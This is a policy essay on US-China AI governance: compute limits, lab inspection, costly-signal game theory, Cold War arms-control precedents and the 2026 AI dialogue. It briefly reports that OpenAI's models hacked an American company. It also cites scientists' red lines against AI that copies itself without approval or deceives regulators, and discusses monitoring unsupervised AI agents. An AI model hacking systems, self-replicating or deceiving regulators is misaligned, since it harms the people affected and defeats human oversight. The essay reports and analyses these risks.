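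This is why the draft bans research. The ban is probably its hardest rule to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a better training method, and the evidence could fit in a notebook. If a discovery makes the limits unsafe, the draft lets its technical body tighten them immediately for 30 days, but someone would first have to report the discovery.

Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers questions or by distilling it from a stronger model. Ansari concludes that governments will eventually have to test what models can do as well as limit training. Baker and colleagues doubt that any compute limit can last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to learn about new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

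### Whole-Lab Inspection

A week after AI company employees published their July 2026 letter, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed that American inspectors work in Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors in American ones. Choussat and Khoja (2026) call this method Whole-Lab Inspection in their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*.

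Inspectors would have read-only access to a company's messages, work records, code and logs of how it uses its chips. They would also visit laboratories and data centres and question employees. AI systems could search the records and point inspectors to possible violations. Choussat and Khoja say that companies already keep most of this information, and that many record employees' screens and keystrokes, so the main task would be giving inspectors access.

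Inspecting what chips are used for would let governments set limits that cannot be enforced by counting chips. To restrict automated AI research, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether they were meant to make models more capable. Governments could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision and bar them from starting training runs. Another rule might allow further training for safety or medicine but forbid it for general skills.

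The paper concludes that a slowdown needs political will but no new technology, and that inspections of this kind could support it for many years. Three problems make the claim about inspections doubtful.

#### Trade secrets

An inspector could read nearly all of a project on the first day, while a spy may get part of it after months of work. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would reveal little that rivals could not get anyway, because employees change jobs and foreign governments steal research, but this understates how much more an inspector could learn.

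The United States would have more to lose because its models are ahead. Inspections would reveal the research secrets that, in Gan's model, protect a lead better than chip controls do. If the agreement collapsed after a year, Chinese developers could restart with everything American developers knew. The United States would still have far more compute but would have lost much of its research lead.

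Narrower access would reduce the loss. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national inspection office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews, and that auditors could pass on only a little information. They also cite work by Ben Harack and colleagues on physically isolating volunteer auditors. AI auditors could erase what they had read, but both governments would first have to trust the AI. The plan is quick to introduce because the access is simple, and each of these safeguards would make it less simple.

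#### Hidden projects

Inspectors at Alibaba or OpenAI would not see a government project elsewhere. To find one, Choussat and Khoja rely on chipmakers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data. These methods exist, but the inventory example shows how much a small error could hide. The plan would therefore need a chip registry and a search for older chips, as well as inspectors in laboratories.

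Company logs are also easier to fake with a government's help. A company acting alone would struggle to falsify its messages, code and chip records consistently, but if its government organised the deception, its cloud provider and chip supplier might cooperate too. Inspectors could compare the logs with power use and with what employees told them, but the deception would be much harder to detect than the kind corporate auditors ordinarily face.

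#### Algorithmic progress

Whole-Lab Inspection handles this problem better than a compute limit if the progress happens in an inspected laboratory. Inspectors could see a new training method while researchers were developing it, and could stop AI agents from searching for more. But universities and small companies would remain outside the system, and a hidden project could use whatever they published.

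If the compute needed kept falling by two-thirds each year, 20,000 hidden H100s would be equivalent to 60,000 today after one year and nearly five million after five. A slowdown would reduce that rate by an unknown amount. Choussat and Khoja expect governments to use the time to develop better checks, so their plan depends on new technology later, even if it can start without any.

Two willing governments could therefore use existing methods to begin a slowdown at the known laboratories, but they could not be confident that those methods alone would sustain it for many years.

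### Which limits to choose

| | MIRI draft | Whole-Lab Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Slow the most dangerous development |
| Main object of the checks | Chips, training runs and researchers everywhere | Work inside leading AI companies |
| What the inspected side reveals | Where its chips are and what they do, plus code and data for monitored runs | Almost everything a company is working on |
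| Response to cheating or refusal | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Export controls, cyberattacks or sabotage of suppliers |
| Greatest weakness | A limit too low for any inventory to enforce | Projects outside the inspected companies |

The MIRI draft has become harder to carry out. In August 2025, it assumed that existing models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new ones. AI systems now do more of that research, so inspectors would also have to watch how companies use the models they already have. That favours combining the draft's chip registry with inspectors inside the largest laboratories.

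Negotiators could start with incident reports and tests of released models, which reveal few secrets. They could begin a chip registry at the same time, before agreeing on any limit, because inspectors would later have to find any chips added in the meantime. The first limit on training could then be high enough for governments to detect a serious violation using the registry, and they could lower it as their count of chips improved. Inspectors in laboratories could initially examine only the largest computing jobs and the use of AI agents in research, leaving most of a company's code and messages private.

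Built-in metering will take too long to develop to be ready for a first agreement, which is a reason to fund it now. Baker and colleagues propose pilot projects and independent attempts to break each device before mass production. The United States and China could do some of that work separately, but each would eventually have to let the other examine its designs.

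## Holding talks that build enough trust to agree

Before Washington and Beijing let each other's inspectors into their data centres, each has to believe that the other might keep an agreement. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) defines trust as the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. For an AI agreement, that is the probability that the rival's payoffs are those of an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Kydd argues that states can build trust by taking risks that an untrustworthy state would avoid.

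When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they hugged and Trump praised their "very special relationship", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Such friendliness gives American officials little evidence about whether China would obey a limit on AI training, because a government that planned to cheat would be just as friendly.

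### How a signal changes a belief

Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is trustworthy at 40 percent, and Beijing then issues a statement in favour of safe AI. An untrustworthy government might do that just as readily as a trustworthy one, so the estimate should stay at 40 percent. Now suppose Beijing lets American engineers into a data centre. If a trustworthy government would do this 80 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 percent, Washington should raise its estimate to 73 percent. If an untrustworthy government would instead do it 50 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 52 percent, barely above the one-half threshold in the earlier assurance game.

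A *costly signal* is an action that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by faking. It also exposes a trustworthy state to exploitation, so Kydd proposes that states start with a step large enough to deter faking but small enough to limit that risk, before deciding on the main agreement.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested his theory with payoffs that make the right size for the first step easy to calculate. In units of a third of a dollar, a trustworthy player gets 3 for joint restraint and 2 for racing while the other player holds back. An untrustworthy player gets 2 for joint restraint and 3 for racing while the other holds back. Either kind gets 1 if both players race and 0 for holding back while the other races. Let t be the initial level of trust and s the stakes of the first step divided by those of the main agreement.

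- An untrustworthy player who takes the first step loses s, whatever the partner does. With probability t, the partner is trustworthy and the player gains 2 by cheating in the main agreement. Pretending does not pay if s is greater than 2t.
- A trustworthy player who takes the first step gains s + 2 if the partner is trustworthy and loses s otherwise. The step is worth the risk if t(s + 2) is at least (1 − t)s. When t is below 1/2, this means that s can be no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

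The table also includes the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, in which racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3. Here, pretending has to lower the pretender's payoff by more than 3t.

| Initial trust | Smallest step an untrustworthy player refuses | The same, if racing alone is worth 4 | Largest step a trustworthy player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
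| 30% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 4.00 |

Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. That holds with the experiment's payoffs, but at 10 percent trust the first step's stakes must be 20 to 25 percent of the main agreement's, and no diplomat can measure stakes that precisely. If the payoff for racing alone is 4, no first step can fully separate trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones once trust falls below one in six. Reassurance is therefore harder when governments think winning the AI race would be decisive.

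Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and paired them at random to play this game. Each player knew their own type and the odds that their partner was trustworthy. As Kydd predicted, trustworthy pairs cooperated most often when the first step had intermediate stakes. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest.

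But cooperation was much rarer than the theory predicted. When players began with a one-in-three chance of a trustworthy partner, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from heads of government, but they had clear rules and could see exactly what their partner had done, which governments often cannot.

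### Starting with small steps

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of this idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond with a step of its own choosing. If the other side responds, the next step is larger. Each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it.

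An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center describes how President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, used the approach in 1963. That June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, the two governments agreed on a hotline ten days later, and they signed the partial test ban in August.

Osgood advises starting with small steps, but Kydd finds that a step must involve some sacrifice to be convincing. A series of steps can partly resolve this conflict if the sacrifices grow, because the early steps build enough trust for each side to risk something larger.

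### The Soviet test moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the Reagan administration kept testing. American officials said that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests and that nobody could verify a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

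The officials' argument was reasonable, because a hostile government that had just finished its tests could have stopped for a few months without losing much. The moratorium became more convincing the longer it lasted, but it did not change American policy.

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests did give scientists an opportunity, and in May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor test sites in both countries. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. Soviet governments had long treated such visits as spying, so allowing this one was a more credible signal than the moratorium. The access had limits, and when the Soviets resumed testing, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test.

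The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) and found that scientists from both sides helped persuade Gorbachev to stop testing, extend the moratorium and accept foreign monitors. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov could take proposals directly to Gorbachev, who could adopt them quickly. American scientists could lobby many more people but found it harder to change policy. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year, but congressional leaders dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October.

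The two governments later took up the scientists' work. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that this helped arms control progress. In 1990 the governments agreed on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and ratified the treaty. The scientists had shown that monitoring was possible, but it became part of a treaty only after both governments wanted a treaty.

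Gorbachev also reassured Western leaders through reforms at home, such as releasing the dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986. Washington could not exploit Sakharov's release as it could a one-sided cut in missiles, so Gorbachev could take that step while trust was low. A government might send a similar signal by putting binding safety rules on its own AI developers, provided the rules were strict enough that a government determined to win at any risk would refuse them.

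### The paired reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons, remove other short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to respond. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar measures. The two countries took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service without negotiating a treaty.

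The exchange followed Osgood's method closely, but conditions were unusually good. The two governments had been cooperating for years, and nuclear artillery in Europe had lost most of its purpose when the Warsaw Pact ended. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, Washington worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the country broke up. Each side therefore benefited from its own cuts, and Washington even more from Moscow's. There were no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it had promised.

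Washington and Beijing could pair steps in the same way on AI. For example, each could secure its developers' models against theft, which would make it safer even if the other did nothing. But an untrustworthy government would also want to do this, so such steps can reduce the danger without building much trust.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called them "candid and constructive" and said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had supported the UN as the main forum for global rules and objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides announced no agreement.

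In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the two presidents also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, but the White House statement covered only the decision to use the weapons. A military could comply with it and still use AI to sort the radar data a president relies on. The statement was political, not a treaty, and included no way to check compliance.

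Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. At the September summit, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The same summit produced the agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.

The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and would meet again by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it artificial intelligence, did not mention a new name and said the next round would be in November. The name would matter if one side later argued that the channel covered only systems far more capable than today's.

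The incident channel is a *confidence-building measure*, a limited step that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other. Berkowitz notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. In July, OpenAI's models hacked an American company. If they had hacked a Chinese one, Beijing might have mistaken it for an attack by the US government. The two governments had yet to decide whether Washington would have to report such an accident immediately or could investigate first.

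A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for the missing definition. Each agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might cause a nuclear explosion. A channel is also useful only if both sides answer it. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

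The US and Chinese presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and discussed AI, trade, Iran and oil shipments. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to the article, Trump said that they had talked about superintelligence but had not gone into a definition.

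AsiaOne quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent describing the understanding on military AI in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would require a person to approve every target that an armed drone selects. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", under which a person could approve an operation and leave thousands of later decisions to machines.

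AsiaOne's report does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, although one was due that month. By early December, the talks had produced a promise to communicate about incidents and several statements about human control. None of these set a binding limit on what developers or armies may build.

### Chip curbs on the eve of the summit

The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on chips and remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect the day the presidents met.

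The timing may have given Washington leverage, because Beijing could see that its access to computing power would get worse without an agreement, and the United States had something more to offer. But Bessent told CNBC after the summit that remote access "has been curtailed" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He did not suggest that China could regain access by accepting safety rules.

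The other interpretation is that the curbs undercut the talks by making Washington look determined to win. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 50 percent chance that Washington was trustworthy. Suppose also that a trustworthy American government would have issued the rule 60 percent of the time, to close a loophole, and an untrustworthy one would have issued it 90 percent of the time. After seeing the rule, Beijing should lower its estimate to 40 percent. This modest drop would be enough to make racing the better choice in the earlier assurance game.

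The second interpretation fits the evidence better, since Washington offered no exchange. The damage was limited, because Xi went ahead with the meeting and the two presidents still planned to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. But Xi risked little by attending. The curbs would be more likely to do harm if the talks next turned to something riskier, such as admitting inspectors.

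Washington could have kept the rule and still sent a clearer signal by telling Beijing in advance what the rule was for and which verified Chinese commitments would lead the United States to relax it.

### What unofficial talks can do

In *track-two dialogue*, people without authority to negotiate, such as scientists and former officials, discuss problems their governments may not be ready to take up. The best-known example on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists.

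*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes early statements from a series of meetings between scientists. In 2023 they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing the next year they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They also set out "red lines" there, including AI systems that copy themselves without human approval or deceive regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, they identified research on verification as a possible area of cooperation.

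These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific dangers. They are weaker evidence about the two governments, because scientists who attend such meetings are more likely to be worried already. Evangelista's findings suggest that participants' access to their leaders matters. China's government is centralised, as the Soviet Union's was, so one trusted adviser might achieve more in Beijing than many conferences. But Gorbachev already wanted to end the arms race when Velikhov brought him ideas, and scientists can't give a leader that motive.

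The seismologists did practical work as well as issuing statements. American and Chinese engineers could do the equivalent for AI by building a device that checks how a data centre uses its chips, installing it in a small facility in each country and publishing the results of attempts to fool it.

### Topics that rivals can safely discuss

Each side worries that talks about safety will help the other build better AI. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers:

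1. Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere.
2. It may help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
3. It may reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
4. A partner may use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

One comparison of four areas of work found verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than evaluations or infrastructure. Verification usually means confirming a claim that a developer has already made, so it need not reveal anything new about a model. Protocols, such as a common form for reporting incidents, mostly record what both sides already know.

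Evaluations are riskier because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Asking early language models to "think step by step" improved their answers on many tasks, and a rival could use a similar discovery to improve its own systems. A rival could also use computers shared for testing safe models to train dangerous ones.

Verification still has risks. Engineers might need to know how a rival's chips work, and one side could design a checking device with a hidden flaw. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They ranked topics by how safe it is to cooperate on them, but did not study the benefits of cooperation.

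In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars to find topics on which the two countries already agree. The overlap was strongest on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, and using AI to improve safety. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, testing, outside audits and licensing, and weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on chips and data.

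Negotiators could easily misunderstand each other. China and the United States both test models for dangerous chemical knowledge. A Chinese state research institute treated this knowledge as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, whereas American officials asked how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft left them out.

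The comparison is also dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Agreement on paper may also be greatest where little is at stake. Two governments can easily agree that AI should be reliable, but neither learns from this whether the other would stop a training run.

### Setting up the talks

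Combining the two studies with the historical cases suggests an agenda like this:

| Topic | Who should take part | What to share | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Duty officers with access to leaders and companies | When it began, which systems it affects, whether it is under control | Model weights, and security flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Definitions and safety protocols | Regulators and companies | Existing rules and reporting forms | Secret national security tests |
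| Verification | Scientists and engineers first, then officials | Open designs and the results of attacks on them | Designs of the newest chips |
| Dangerous capabilities | Government testing institutes | Which dangers each side tests for, and what result would make it act | Test questions, and methods of getting more out of a model |
| Reliability and content labels | Standards bodies and companies | Draft standards | Very little |

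Incident notices should come first because the two governments have already agreed to exchange them. The duty officers will depend on companies, which usually find out about an accident first. Washington cannot warn Beijing within an hour if an American developer can wait a week before telling Washington. Each country therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report accidents quickly, and could adopt one without waiting for the other.

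Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments also discuss how to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. The topic is promising because neither side would want such groups to steal its models, and they can compare general security standards without revealing how a particular company protects its models.

#### Keeping safety apart from trade

Bessent has negotiated with China on both AI and trade, and the presidents discuss both at the same summits. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, either government might cancel the AI talks in protest. China suspended climate and military talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and arms-control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

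The incident channel should be separate from everything else, with its own staff and a written promise to keep it open during disputes. Neither government should receive a tariff cut for answering an emergency call. In talks on training limits, however, China may accept inspectors only in return for chips or chipmaking machines, and a rule against discussing those would remove the main thing the United States has to offer. The two governments could leave chips and chipmaking machines out of the early safety talks and discuss them when they negotiate limits.

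George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build mutual trust. That may improve relations, but a government profits from buying soybeans whether or not it is trustworthy. Each government can learn how the other would behave under an AI agreement only by asking for something that involves AI.

### Do talks only buy time?

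Sceptics object that a rival can keep talking while it catches up, and that a government can use talks as an excuse to do nothing itself.

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cutting their forces in central Europe but never agreed on any cuts. The Nixon administration had wanted the talks partly to stop Congress from bringing American troops home unilaterally. The talks taught each side a lot about the other's forces, but this was a small result for more than fifteen years of meetings. After Soviet policy changed, new negotiations produced a treaty in under two years.

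The first objection applies only if talking makes a government hold something back. During the 2026 talks, the United States tightened its chip controls and its companies kept training new models, so China gained no time. China would gain time if Washington postponed a useful control to protect the next summit, or paused its own developers in return for a promise to keep talking.

A government can guard against this by refusing to make concessions just to get a meeting, and by giving up a control only in exchange for something it can check. It can also set deadlines. For example, if the two sides have not agreed within six months on what counts as an incident, they could hand the question to a smaller group or admit that the effort has failed.

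The second objection is more serious for the United States, where the administration can respond to calls for domestic rules by pointing to the dialogue. But Congress has no reason to delay those rules for the talks, because talks do not make a model safer and ordinary safety rules are worth having whatever China does.

### Signs that a dialogue is working

| Working | Only for show |
|---|---|
| Both governments publish the same definition of an incident | Each describes the agreement in its own terms |
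| Duty officers regularly test the channel and use it when something goes wrong | Nobody can say who would answer a call |
| Engineers and military officers attend, and the same people come back | Delegations change and read out prepared positions |
| Meetings continue during a dispute over trade or Taiwan | One side cancels after the next tariff or chip rule |
| A government does something that a state bent on racing would refuse, such as admitting foreign engineers to a data centre | Promises cost nothing to make and nobody can check them |

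By these signs, the dialogue had achieved little by early December 2026, but it was only about ten weeks old. The January trade deadline will show whether it can survive a dispute. The incident channel could be useful sooner, because even governments that completely distrust each other may want to know that an attack was an accident.
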